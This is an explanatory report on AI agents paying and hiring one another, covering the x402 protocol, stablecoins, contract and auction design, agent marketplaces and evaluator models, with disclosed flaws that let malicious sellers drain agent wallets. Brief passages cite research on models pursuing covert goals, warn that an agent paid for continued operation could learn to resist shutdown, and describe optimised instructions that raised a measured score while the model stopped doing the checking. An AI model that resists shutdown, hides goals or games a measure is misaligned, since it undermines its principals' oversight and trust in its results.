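# How AI agents pay and reward one another

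## Why one AI agent would pay another

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, such as running code, searching the web or sending payments. Some agents can now buy things from other agents, including data, computing time, translations and code reviews. A person usually sets the budget but may never see the individual purchases.

Suppose a furniture importer asks an agent to compare a year of shipping costs from Vietnam to Rotterdam. The agent lacks the prices for March, which another company's agent sells for a fifth of a cent. The first agent requests the data over the web and gets back the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. Its software sends the request again with a payment attached, and the data arrive. *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, by Airre and Lijour, describes this sequence in x402, an open protocol for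 paying for web requests.

The purchase makes sense because the alternatives cost more. The buyer might spend several cents of model time finding the March prices in port bulletins. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list the options for an agent in this position: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an agent that has earned its trust, or hire an agent it doesn't know. An unknown agent may charge the least, but the buyer then has to pay to check what it delivers.

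The importer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent pays from an agent wallet, an account it can send money from, usually within limits set by the principal. The seller's principal is also a company, and it receives the fifth of a cent. Airre and Lijour would not give the model direct access to the funds. It could only propose a payment, and separate software would check the proposal against the recipients, purpose, maximum amount and expiry date that the principal approved. A larger budget lets the agent stop less often to ask for permission, but puts more money at risk.

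### Money, reputation and the training signal

Researchers use the word "reward" for more than one thing. It can mean money that moves from one wallet to another, where the recipient can spend it. It can also mean credit or reputation, a record of past conduct that others consult before they deal with an agent. An agent can't spend its reputation directly, but it can use it to get work.

The remaining sense comes from machine learning. While developers train a model, their software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Nobody pays this score to anyone, and scoring stops when training stops, although the behaviour it produced remains. So selling the March prices doesn't change the selling model unless its developers later train it on sales records, using earnings as the score.

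### Why money affects a model that needs nothing

A language model has no rent to pay, and promising it money does very little. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. Some prompts offered pay for each correct answer. The offer had no detectable effect, and there was room for one, since the models solved only a quarter of the Sudokus without it. (A cap on the length of each answer may have left little scope for working harder.)

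Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they appeared to favour. They had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. Then they asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models, judging blind, preferred the work done for a high-ranking outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

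That result suggests that money matters to an agent most directly through its principal's instructions. An agent told to maximise profit, or to finish a job for under five dollars, has to take prices into account. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how closely models follow payoffs stated in a prompt. In one experiment, an agent could keep a sure payoff of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. Uncovering the danger was worth 1.0 to the pair, but the agent that paid the fee received only a share of that. With a fee of 0.10, the agent came out ahead by paying only if its share was above 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid the fee when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid it when its share was just above.

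Anthropic's Fable 5 kept checking in 97.9 percent of the cases where checking left it worse off, even though it could state the payoffs correctly. Training probably explains that difference, and it is the second way money can matter, because a model may have habits about costs and earnings that nobody wrote into the prompt. These habits may not be stable: in a fuller version of the game, without scripted partners, Fable 5's rate of checking fell from 55.6 percent when checks were free to 5.6 percent at a fee of 0.15.

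An agent may also need a budget for the task itself. An agent with 40 cents left cannot buy a 50-cent dataset, however it was trained. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared messages about money with actual resources in 240 runs on two models. A message about a bonus and continued employment had no detectable effect. A larger model, a bigger computing budget and a second try after failure raised success on scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at almost five times the cost across the whole set of tasks. The experiment was small, since Su paid no real money and only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement. Still, it supports Su's definition of a real incentive as a quantity that the principal sets and the agent can observe, that depends on a verified result, and that changes what the agent can do or obtain.

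Su also warns that an agent whose pay depends on its continued operation would lose that pay if it were shut down, and that a capable enough agent could learn to protect itself against shutdown.

### The principal-agent problem along a chain

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to see. The "agent" can be a person or software. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea both to people who delegate to models and to models that delegate to other models. It distinguishes hidden information, which the agent has before the deal, from hidden action, which the agent takes afterwards.

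Models may have interests of their own. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which models pursued covert goals. Tomašev and colleagues note similar experiments but think most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They add that a badly specified training objective can produce bad work even without one. Whether models have their own interests matters less in a market, because the hired agent works for a company that has an interest in keeping its costs down.

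Suppose the importer also wants 200 product descriptions in German, and her agent hires a translation agent. She does not know whether her own agent can judge German prose (hidden information) or whether it tried several sellers or took the first on the list (hidden action). She may not know that the seller exists, and her agent lacks information about how well the seller handles furniture vocabulary and which model it runs once it has the job.

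Suppose a large model costs the seller 60 cents for the whole job and gets 190 descriptions right, while a small one costs 10 cents and gets 160 right. For a flat fee of $2.00, the seller keeps $1.40 with the large model and $1.90 with the small one, so it uses the small one. Paying one cent per correct description does not change that, since the seller keeps $1.30 with the large model and $1.50 with the small one. At two cents, it keeps more with the large model, $3.20 compared with $3.10. The large model becomes more profitable above about 1.67 cents, the rate at which 30 more correct descriptions cover the extra 50 cents of cost.

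The buyer may not want to pay that much. If a correct description is worth 5 cents to the importer, she nets $6.40 with the one-cent rate and the weaker model, and only $5.70 with the two-cent rate. The two-cent rate is better for her if a correct description is worth 20 cents, because she then nets $34.20 instead of $30.40.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out the general case. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a seller that bills this way gains by padding its answers or by quietly running a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson consider a seller that receives a share α of the value of the result. They assume that quality rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

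q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the best quality the model can reach and k is how fast it gets there. If each token costs c, in units of the task's value, the seller does nothing unless its share α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that point it works until another token would cost more than it brings in, which gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α). The buyer keeps the share 1 − α, and for any one model the buyer's best offer is α = √τ. If τ is 0.04, for instance, the buyer should offer 20 percent and will get 80 percent of the model's best quality. When the seller can choose between models, it may switch to the stronger one at a further threshold, as in the translation example. Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six pairs of open-weight models, and simple learning programs playing buyer and seller settled close to the predicted terms.

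All of this assumes that the buyer can measure quality, but measures can be misleading. Malenfant used software to rewrite a model's instructions to raise its score in the checking game. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, even though the model almost stopped checking. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero. An agent paid for a measured result could take the same kind of shortcut.

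Longer chains are more likely to fail. Airre and Lijour point out that if each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of d unchecked steps succeeds with probability p^d, so a chain of five steps that are each 95 percent reliable succeeds only 77 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about intent, because an agent that carries out any request short of a clear violation will pass a slightly wrong instruction down the chain, and the next agent will do the same.

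### Rules that make honesty pay: the second-price auction

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Rauba and colleagues describe a mechanism as a pair of rules, one for what happens and one for who pays what. In a second-price auction, for example, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

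Suppose three agents want the same hour on a processor. It is worth 10 cents to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If each bids what the hour is worth to it, A wins, pays B's bid of 7 cents and gains 3 cents.

A gains nothing by bidding less than 10 cents. A bid of 8 still wins and still costs 7, while a bid of 6 loses the hour to B, along with the 3 cents A would have gained. B could win by bidding 11, but would then pay A's 10 cents for something worth 7. More generally, let v be what the hour is worth to a bidder and p the highest bid among its rivals. If p is below v, the bidder gains v − p by winning, and any bid above p wins. If p is above v, winning means a loss, and any bid below p avoids it. A bid of exactly v wins in the first case and loses in the second, so the bidder does not need to know p. Economists call a rule with this property incentive-compatible. If the winner paid its own bid instead,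 A would want to bid just over 7 and would have to guess that number.

Bidders can collude in this auction. If A and B have the same owner, B can bid nothing so that A pays 4 cents instead of 7. The auction also deals only with hidden information. If it is reversed to hire a translator, so that the lowest bidder gets the job at the second-lowest price, sellers have a reason to state their true costs but none to do the work well. Auctions that divide work inside a team of models have the same problem.

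### Two early designs

Decades before language models, *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers could contract with one another. A machine with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement stating who is eligible and what a bid should contain. Idle machines reply with bids, and the manager awards the contract. A contractor can split its task and become a manager in turn, forming a chain like the importer's. In Smith's example, a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic, machine 25 requests sensor data from a certain area, machine 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract to use two of them.

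The machines bid by describing their abilities, and no money changes hands. Smith doubted that a single number could rank tasks, because the machines would have to agree on what was important, and importance might have more than one dimension. He could also assume the machines were honest, because they were working together on one problem.

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) drops that assumption and considers software that belongs to different owners with different goals. Miller and Drexler called their approach "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs charge one another for services, the machine charges them for memory and processor time, and the user ultimately pays the costs. A program can judge from the price how much the rest of the system needs a resource, although Smith thought a single number too crude for this purpose. Miller and Drexler wanted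 prices to guide software's choices, "not to make software sweat", which is still a good answer to the question of why anyone would pay something that has no needs. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), proposes auctioning processor time. Programs would also pay rent for memory, and the system would evict those that could not pay.

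Miller and Drexler foresaw several practical problems. For small enough transactions, the overhead of bookkeeping exceeds what the market saves. Bad reputations are useless where a program can easily take a new name, so buyers have to look for good reputations instead. A newcomer can make up for having no history by posting a cash bond that it forfeits if it fails. They also knew of no secure way for machines that distrust each other to exchange money without a trusted third machine acting as a bank.

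### What to ask about any payment

Agents now pay under many different arrangements, and the same few questions help in judging each of them.

- Who pays whom? A person who buys shoes through an assistant is paying a shop, and published figures often count such purchases together with payments between agents.
- Whose money is it? An agent's wallet may hold its principal's funds, its own earnings or play money in an experiment, and a loss means something different in each case.
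- What does the buyer get? It may be data, labour, computing time or a secret.
- How does anyone check delivery? Tomašev and colleagues note that software can verify a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research requires either a trusted supplier or expensive oversight.
- Who can stop the payment, and until when? A principal can discard a draft email at no cost. A completed trade or a deleted database is much harder to undo, so the power to stop has to come before the agent acts.

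## x402: paying for a web request with digital dollars

The furniture importer's agent bought its March shipping prices through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the code 402 that the seller's server sent back. Web servers answer every request with a code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. A 1997 version of the web's rules reserved 402 for sites that might one day charge for access. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts that no payment system of the time could handle the small sums involved, and the code went unused for more than twenty years.

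Coinbase has since handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the x402 Foundation launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

### One payment, from request to delivery

x402 payments usually move over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Most of these payments use Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. The money is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues and aims to keep worth one US dollar. The March prices of a fifth of a cent equal 0.002 USDC.

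1. **Request.** The agent's software asks the seller's server for the prices, much as a browser asks for a page. The agent has no account with the seller and no password.
2. **Price.** The server replies with the code 402 and a list of payment options. Each option gives an amount, a token and the recipient's address.
3. **Authorisation.** The agent's software picks an option and uses the wallet's secret key to sign a permission to move 0.002 USDC to that address. No money has moved yet. For USDC on Base, the permission also carries an expiry time and a one-time number, so the seller can't cash it late or twice.
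4. **Check and settlement.** The software repeats the request with the signed permission attached. The server forwards the permission to a facilitator, a service that checks it, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. Settlement happens when the blockchain records the transfer.
5. **Delivery.** The server sends the prices, along with a confirmation that the payment settled.

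Since version 2 of the protocol, released in December 2025, the price, the signed permission and the confirmation have each been sent in a labelled field before the message's contents. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* lists these fields as PAYMENT-REQUIRED, PAYMENT-SIGNATURE and PAYMENT-RESPONSE.

No step in this sequence requires a person's approval, so if the importer wants to approve purchases, her agent's software has to get her approval before it signs. After it signs, she has very little time to stop the payment before it settles. Once it settles, only the seller can send the money back.

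### Who has to trust whom

The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so a facilitator can't raise the price or send the money elsewhere. The buyer still has to trust its own software not to sign a bad offer, Circle to keep each token worth a dollar, and the seller to deliver.

The seller usually relies on the facilitator to check the payment instead of inspecting the blockchain itself. It hands over the data when the facilitator reports that the payment is good. Since one facilitator serves many sellers, an error in its software can affect all of them at once. Four Pillars' *Centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* discusses research on this problem that the USENIX Security conference accepted for 2026. The researchers found 31 vulnerabilities, which could lead to stolen funds or let buyers get paid services for free.

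The facilitator takes a smaller risk. It pays a network fee for every transaction it submits, including worthless ones, but it doesn't hold the buyer's money.

Either the buyer or the seller also has to go first. If the seller sends the data after the check but before settlement, it may never receive the money, for instance because the buyer empties the wallet in between. Waiting for settlement avoids that risk, but the buyer then pays before receiving anything.

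### When the seller does not deliver

x402 has no refund procedure. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 12 systems and standards for commerce among agents, and noted that x402 authorises a payment without establishing that the work meets what the parties agreed. Nor does it supply anyone to accept or reject the work. The blockchain's record proves that 0.002 USDC moved from one address to another, but it doesn't show whether the prices arrived.

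A cardholder in the same position can dispute the charge with the bank, while the importer's agent can ask the seller for a refund and stop buying there. The agent can pay and receive nothing even if the seller is honest, because the connection may fail after settlement. If the agent's software then starts over, it may pay twice.

Small payments limit how much an agent can lose if a seller doesn't deliver. Suppose the agent needs 1,000 price records at a fifth of a cent each. If it pays the full $2.00 in advance and the seller disappears, it loses all of it. If it pays for each record separately and stops the first time one fails to arrive, it loses a fifth of a cent.

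That protection works only when the buyer can see the failure. A seller that invents plausible prices for March will be paid for all 1,000 records, and the importer may find out when she compares the prices with her invoices. Some marketplaces use escrow and reputation records to deal with bad work, but x402 includes neither.

### The flaws that V12 disclosed

On 22 October 2026 the security firm V12 published an account of 25 flaws in the x402 software kits, the ready-made code that developers use to add the protocol to their programs. V12 rated three flaws critical, 13 high and nine medium or low, and described the critical ones in detail, according to Antipov (2026), in *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?*.

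The most serious flaw for buyers was a missing spending limit. A dishonest seller could ask for the wallet's whole balance of a token, and software that signed payments automatically could approve the transfer. According to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026), this affected only agents that signed automatically and whose developers had set no limit of their own, which included anyone using the kit's default settings.

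Another flaw affected payments on Solana, a rival blockchain to Base. Facilitator software could accept a transaction that moved no money as a valid payment. The seller would then give away its data, and the facilitator would still pay the network fee. The kits come in three programming languages, and only the TypeScript version had this flaw.

The third critical flaw involved websites that let people log in with a wallet instead of a password. A dishonest server could get an agent's software to sign a login message for a different website, then try to use it to take over the user's session there. V12 confirmed that the software would sign such a message, but did not take over a real account.

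V12 reported the critical and high-rated flaws privately on 12 August, and the foundation fixed the three critical ones in releases dated 18 August. By default, the buyer's software now allows at most $1 per payment, and only in dollar stablecoins it recognises. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks that used the flaws.

Even with a cap of $1 per payment, a dishonest seller could charge 500 times the price of the March data, and do so repeatedly. Antipov notes that developers have to set an overall budget separately. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the wallets announced by the internet company Cloudflare also limit single payments but not sequences of them.

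Developers may also not know they need to upgrade. The foundation published no security advisory for the three flaws, and its release notes list the changes without calling them security fixes. When The Hacker News checked on 23 October, the standard tools that warn developers about known flaws returned nothing for the last TypeScript and Python versions before the fixes. The project can issue such warnings, and GitLab's *GHSA-qr2g-p6q7-w82m* (2026) records one from March about an earlier flaw in Solana payments. Announcing a secret flaw can alert attackers, but that was no longer a reason to keep quiet once V12 published the details.

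### Why agents use stablecoins instead of cards

Card processors in the United States commonly charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents per payment, plus a percentage. The fixed fee alone would be about 150 times the March price of a fifth of a cent. Card payments also come in whole cents, so a seller couldn't charge that price by card, but could in USDC, which divides into millionths of a dollar.

Sending USDC on Base costs less than a cent, according to FintecDaily, so a payment of three cents is practical. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis found that more than 87 percent of x402 payments were for less than 10 cents, and that the most common range was 1 to 10 cents.

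For payments below a cent, even this fee can be too much. A network fee of half a cent would be more than twice the price of the March data. The buyer and seller may not notice the fee, because the facilitator pays it, but the facilitator has to recover the cost or treat it as a marketing expense. Blockchains have reduced but not removed the bookkeeping problem that Miller and Drexler foresaw.

An older way around card fees is to prepay. The importer could pay a data company $20 by card, and her agent could draw on that balance for 10,000 records. This works well for a buyer that keeps returning to one seller. x402 helps most when an agent needs one record each from 50 sellers it has never dealt with, because prepaying would require somebody to open 50 accounts and leave money in each.

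Card fees partly pay for handling fraud and disputes, which x402 doesn't do. Going without this protection makes sense for a payment of a fifth of a cent, which nobody would bother to dispute. For a $200 report, the buyer might prefer to pay the card fee and keep the right to dispute the charge.

The token also has to hold its value. A seller that charges a fifth of a cent doesn't want the payment to be worth half that by evening, as could happen with a currency like bitcoin. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a report for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, found that USDC made up 99.6 percent of the money paid through x402, or $52.47 million of $52.68 million. Other dollar stablecoins exist, but with so much of the money in USDC, trouble at Circle would affect almost every buyer and seller using the protocol.

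### The Machine Payments Protocol

The payments company Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, launched a competing design in March 2026, the Machine Payments Protocol or MPP. It offers one-off charges, which work much like x402, and sessions. In a session, as Dune's *Agentic payments* describes it, the agent puts a maximum amount in escrow on the blockchain, the seller keeps a running tally of what the agent uses, and they don't use the blockchain again until they settle. An agent that makes 5,000 requests at a fifth of a cent each owes $10. Paying for each request separately would take 5,000 transfers, while a session needs only a deposit and a settlement or two, so the network fee hardly matters. (Some x402 sellers also let buyers combine purchases into one payment.) MPP isn't limited to stablecoins. Visa contributed a version for cards, and the payments company Lightspark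 contributed one for Bitcoin's Lightning network. Dune counted more than 100 services in the directory on launch day. Early use was light, at about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions in the first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Sun and colleagues found that MPP, like x402, authorises payment without checking what the buyer received.

### How much of the traffic comes from AI agents

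The best-known figures come from Chainalysis, which reported in October 2026 that x402 payments on Base had grown from about 1,500 by mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) puts the later total at about 138.5 million. These are running totals, which can only go up.

Chainalysis attributes these payments to agents because the payments use x402. Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis focused on x402 because Coinbase designed the protocol for commerce between agents. According to Roy, in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, Chainalysis's June report similarly counted the transactions of wallets that interact with x402. But x402 doesn't check whether a buyer is an AI agent. A ten-line script that buys a weather forecast every morning sends the same messages and leaves the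 same record on the blockchain as an agent would.

Chainalysis also found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Around 90 percent of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71 percent a year earlier. These figures are good evidence that developers now fund wallets for continuing work, whereas many were previously experimenting. They don't distinguish agents from scripts, since a developer who runs a script every hour also has to keep its wallet funded.

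TRM Labs tried to make that separation. Hodge started with every payment that passed through a known facilitator on Base, Solana or Polygon, another blockchain, since May 2025. There were 198.9 million of them, worth about $52.7 million, or roughly 26 cents each. He then removed three kinds of payment that were unlikely to be real purchases:

- payments from an address to itself
- bulk flows that came from only one or two payers
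- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

That left $25.62 million, a little under half. To estimate how much of this came from agents, Hodge applied a loose test and a strict one. A payer passed the loose test if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, it also had to keep this up for months, and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. About $1.9 million (7.5 percent) looked like the work of agents by the loose test, and about $154,000 (0.6 percent) by the strict one.

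These percentages depend heavily on the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge reasoned that an agent explores different services, while a script pays the same price to the same seller. The importer's agent would fail this test if it only bought shipping prices, one month of data at a time, for a fifth of a cent each. Hodge acknowledges that many current agents may have a single purpose like this, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because a plain script that buys from a seller with changing prices might pass.

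TRM's result shows that only a small part of the traffic looks like an agent choosing among services. It doesn't explain most of the spending, or prove that the spending came from other kinds of software. The part that looks like agents doesn't seem to be growing steadily either. The number of agents that Hodge identified rose in the spring of 2026, peaked around the middle of the year and then fell, and together they spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that he expected growth to be "exponential". He may be right about x402 as a whole, but TRM's count of agents didn't grow that way in 2026.

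### What else is in the traffic

Scheduled jobs, load tests and people paying themselves all leave records that look like an agent's purchases. Testing may have been especially common early on. PaymentsJournal's *Agentic commerce traffic on Coinbase’s protocol has yet to accelerate* describes a month in early 2026 with about 131,000 payments a day, worth roughly $28,000. Even on the highest-volume day, all the activity appeared to be tests and trial runs.

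Speculation explains another part. Hodge sorted the sellers he could identify on Base by what they sold, and the mix changed sharply over time. In late 2025, much of the money seems to have gone on creating "meme" tokens, which people buy hoping the price will rise. There was also a burst of payments to one AI-analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services returned in mid-2026 through a router that passes on agents' payments.

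Some of the payments may be made only to raise the count. Because the facilitator pays the network fee, someone with two wallets can send the same cent back and forth a million times, producing a million payments and $10,000 of volume without spending anything. Hodge's first check wouldn't catch this, since the two addresses differ, but the third would, because each wallet has only one buyer. An operator with a dozen wallets could pass the third check too. That check also excludes an honest new seller with nine customers.

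A separate study of Base tried to trace who controlled the wallets. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, close to the Chainalysis count for the same blockchain. They classed 21 percent of the payments as fictitious and another 64 percent as transfers within a group of linked wallets. They could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could name, and could not show that a total of about $20.3 million was artificial, so genuine trade could lie anywhere between those two figures. The researchers cautioned that their categories don't establish anyone's intent, and that linked wallets may belong to a real business that keeps its other records elsewhere.

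### Why the counts differ

Analysts can get very different totals from the same public records, depending on which payments they include. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, reports an "adjusted" volume well below TRM's. The data company Bitquery instead counted every payment with the same technical form as x402, whoever submitted it.

| Count | What it includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
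| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | x402 on Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | not given |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted volume | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | payments of the same form on five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

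Chainalysis's and TRM Labs's figures differ largely because they cover different blockchains. Chainalysis's headline figure covers only Base, while TRM adds Solana and Polygon. When FintecDaily includes other blockchains, its total rises to more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, nearly the same dollar value as TRM's. The two firms roughly agree on how many payments took place but disagree on how many to attribute to agents.

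Bitquery's total for one month is $2.6 billion, while TRM's for sixteen months is $52.7 million. Almost nine tenths of Bitquery's total passed through a single contract on the Arbitrum blockchain that moves money between blockchains. These transfers use the same kind of signed permission as an x402 purchase, but nobody is buying data or computing time. Payments on Base and Polygon made up seven tenths of the number of payments Bitquery counted, but came to only about $57,000, or less than half a cent each. Bitquery attributes all of these payments to agents. TRM, which uses a stricter definition, finds at most a fifth of that amount in a month.

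Chainalysis found that most payments were for less than 10 cents, but according to Roy it also found that payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the total value. TRM's average of 26 cents is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical purchase, because relatively few large payments raise it.

In some datasets, the purpose of x402 payments is assumed. Dune labels every x402 payment as commerce between businesses and marks the label as high-confidence, although about half of the value failed TRM's checks for ordinary commerce. Adding up Dune's data therefore gives a large figure for business between machines, regardless of what the payments were for.

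### Agents paying agents

Even TRM's estimate covers only the buyer's side, and neither TRM nor Chainalysis tests whether the recipient is also an agent. Under TRM's loose test, agents could have paid one another at most about $1.9 million through x402 since May 2025, unless the test missed many single-purpose agents.

The agents' purchases suggest that the real amount is smaller. FintecDaily reports that the largest category in the Chainalysis data was model inference, which means running an AI model on a question or a piece of text. An answer might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents. US wallets made 88.1 percent of these payments. The next largest category was access to data and search services. The seller is normally a company with a web server and a price list. Its product may contain an AI model, but the server can accept payments without an agent's involvement.

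These figures also exclude most shopping that people do through an assistant. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for buying from a merchant during a conversation with an AI model, and Google's AP2 provides a way to prove that a user authorised a purchase.

x402 handles one part of trade well, which is paying a posted price for something the seller can send straight back. Hiring another agent for a longer job takes more than that. The buyer has to find a suitable agent, agree on the work and decide whether the result is good enough to pay for.

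## Online marketplaces where agents hire agents

On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX AI, a marketplace where agents can find, hire and pay one another. Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* quotes an OKX spokesperson calling it "Upwork for AI agents", after the website where businesses hire freelancers. Developers list their agents' services and prices in one half of the marketplace. In the other half, people or agents post jobs and agents bid for them.

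### One job on OKX AI

Suppose the furniture importer's agent uses OKX's marketplace to get her 200 product descriptions translated into German. It can hire a translation agent from the listings, or post the job and compare bids. OKX keeps ratings, sales figures and reviews for each seller, so the agent can weigh a low price against a short sales record. Say it accepts a bid of $4.00.

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, holds the $4.00 in escrow as stablecoins until the buyer's side accepts the work. The translation agent delivers the German text, the importer's agent accepts it, and the contract pays the translation agent. The rating that follows is added to the translation agent's record, which is tied to the single identity it uses for all its work on OKX.

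If the two sides disagree about the work, they can use a dispute system from GenLayer, one of OKX's launch partners, according to *Криптобіржа OKX хоче, щоб агенти зі штучним інтелектом платили один одному* (Сизов, 2026). Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* reported before the launch that OKX was still building escrow and dispute handling.

Buyers of standard services pay for each call when they make it, without escrow. Two of the first sellers, CoinAnk and CertiK, work this way or could. CoinAnk sells market data by the query, and CertiK checks whether a crypto wallet or token looks safe before an agent deals with it. These purchases are more like the ones agents make through x402 than like hiring.

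It is hard to tell how much hiring happens. A developer's page on HackQuest, a programming contest site, gives its OKX listing as agent number 4187. If OKX numbers agents in order, there are thousands of listings, but some of those agents may never have been hired. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that OKX's marketing chief, Haider Rafique, predicts a trillion-dollar market for "agentic commerce" within five years, but that is a sales forecast, not a measure of current hiring. He also said the marketplace is for crypto developers and people running one-person businesses. Those people can post jobs themselves, so even a reliable count of finished jobs wouldn't show how many agents had hired agents.

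### Virtuals and the ERC-8183 standard

Virtuals Protocol had a similar system before OKX did. In its Agent Commerce Protocol, the buyer's money also sits in escrow, but a third agent, the evaluator, assesses the work before the money moves. *ERC-8183* (Noda, 2026) puts agents' payments to one another through this system at $3 million. This promotional figure comes from a blockchain company's blog and, like the x402 totals, could include owners paying themselves.

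Virtuals then worked with the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, to turn its system into a standard that any marketplace could use. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, published the draft in February. Under its rules, the importer's job would go like this:

1. The importer's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, which it can't change later.
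2. Buyer and seller settle on $4.00, and the buyer pays it into the contract. From then on the buyer can't take it back on its own.
3. The translation agent submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves or rejects. Approval pays the seller, minus any platform fee, and rejection refunds the buyer.

If the evaluator does nothing, anyone can trigger a refund once the deadline passes. The standard has no appeals process, so a mistaken rejection is final unless the marketplace adds its own dispute system.

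### Who evaluates the work

The evaluator can be the buyer, a smart contract or someone else, including another agent. Making the buyer the evaluator costs nothing extra, but the importer's agent could then reject the translations and use them anyway. The seller would lose the 60 cents it spent on computing.

A smart contract is the safest choice when software can check the result. Sun and colleagues tested ERC-8183 on a local copy of Ethereum's software, using jobs in which the seller had to compute a document's fingerprint. They scripted cases in which the evaluator approved bad work, rejected good work or stayed silent. With an ordinary evaluator, the contract paid for all 12 wrong results and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. A contract that checked the fingerprint itself stopped the 12 bad payments, but still paid for only 8 correct results because the evaluator had to start the check.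 When the seller could start it, all 16 were paid. The researchers chose cases that would cause trouble, so the results show which failures the rules allow, not how often they happen.

No contract can check German prose in this way. The natural evaluator is another model, and it may be wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested 14 models as evaluators on 120 answers from a public dataset, in which people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 answers rated 3 or 4 as good enough to pay for. Qwen3.5 2B, a small open model, approved 57 of the 72 weaker answers and failed to approve 4 of the good ones. The larger 9B version approved only 19 weak answers but failed to approve 19 good ones. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 answers, nearly always because it ran out of its text allowance first. Under ERC-8183, each missing verdict would lead to a refund, whatever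 the quality of the work. Stronger models may judge better, and the human ratings are debatable, especially between a 2 and a 3.

Some developers use several models to check the work. In Chainlink's *Agent Labor*, a small experimental marketplace, several computers each query a model about the work and must agree before the seller gets paid. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. When Sun and colleagues required both Qwen3.5 9B and a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to approve, 17 of the 19 bad approvals still went through. The other two were blocked only because Gemma returned no usable vote. Adding a third model and deciding by majority vote raised bad approvals to 34.

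There is a standard formula for this loss. If the errors of n evaluators have a correlation of ρ with one another, the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are worth 1.75, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### What it costs to bribe an evaluator

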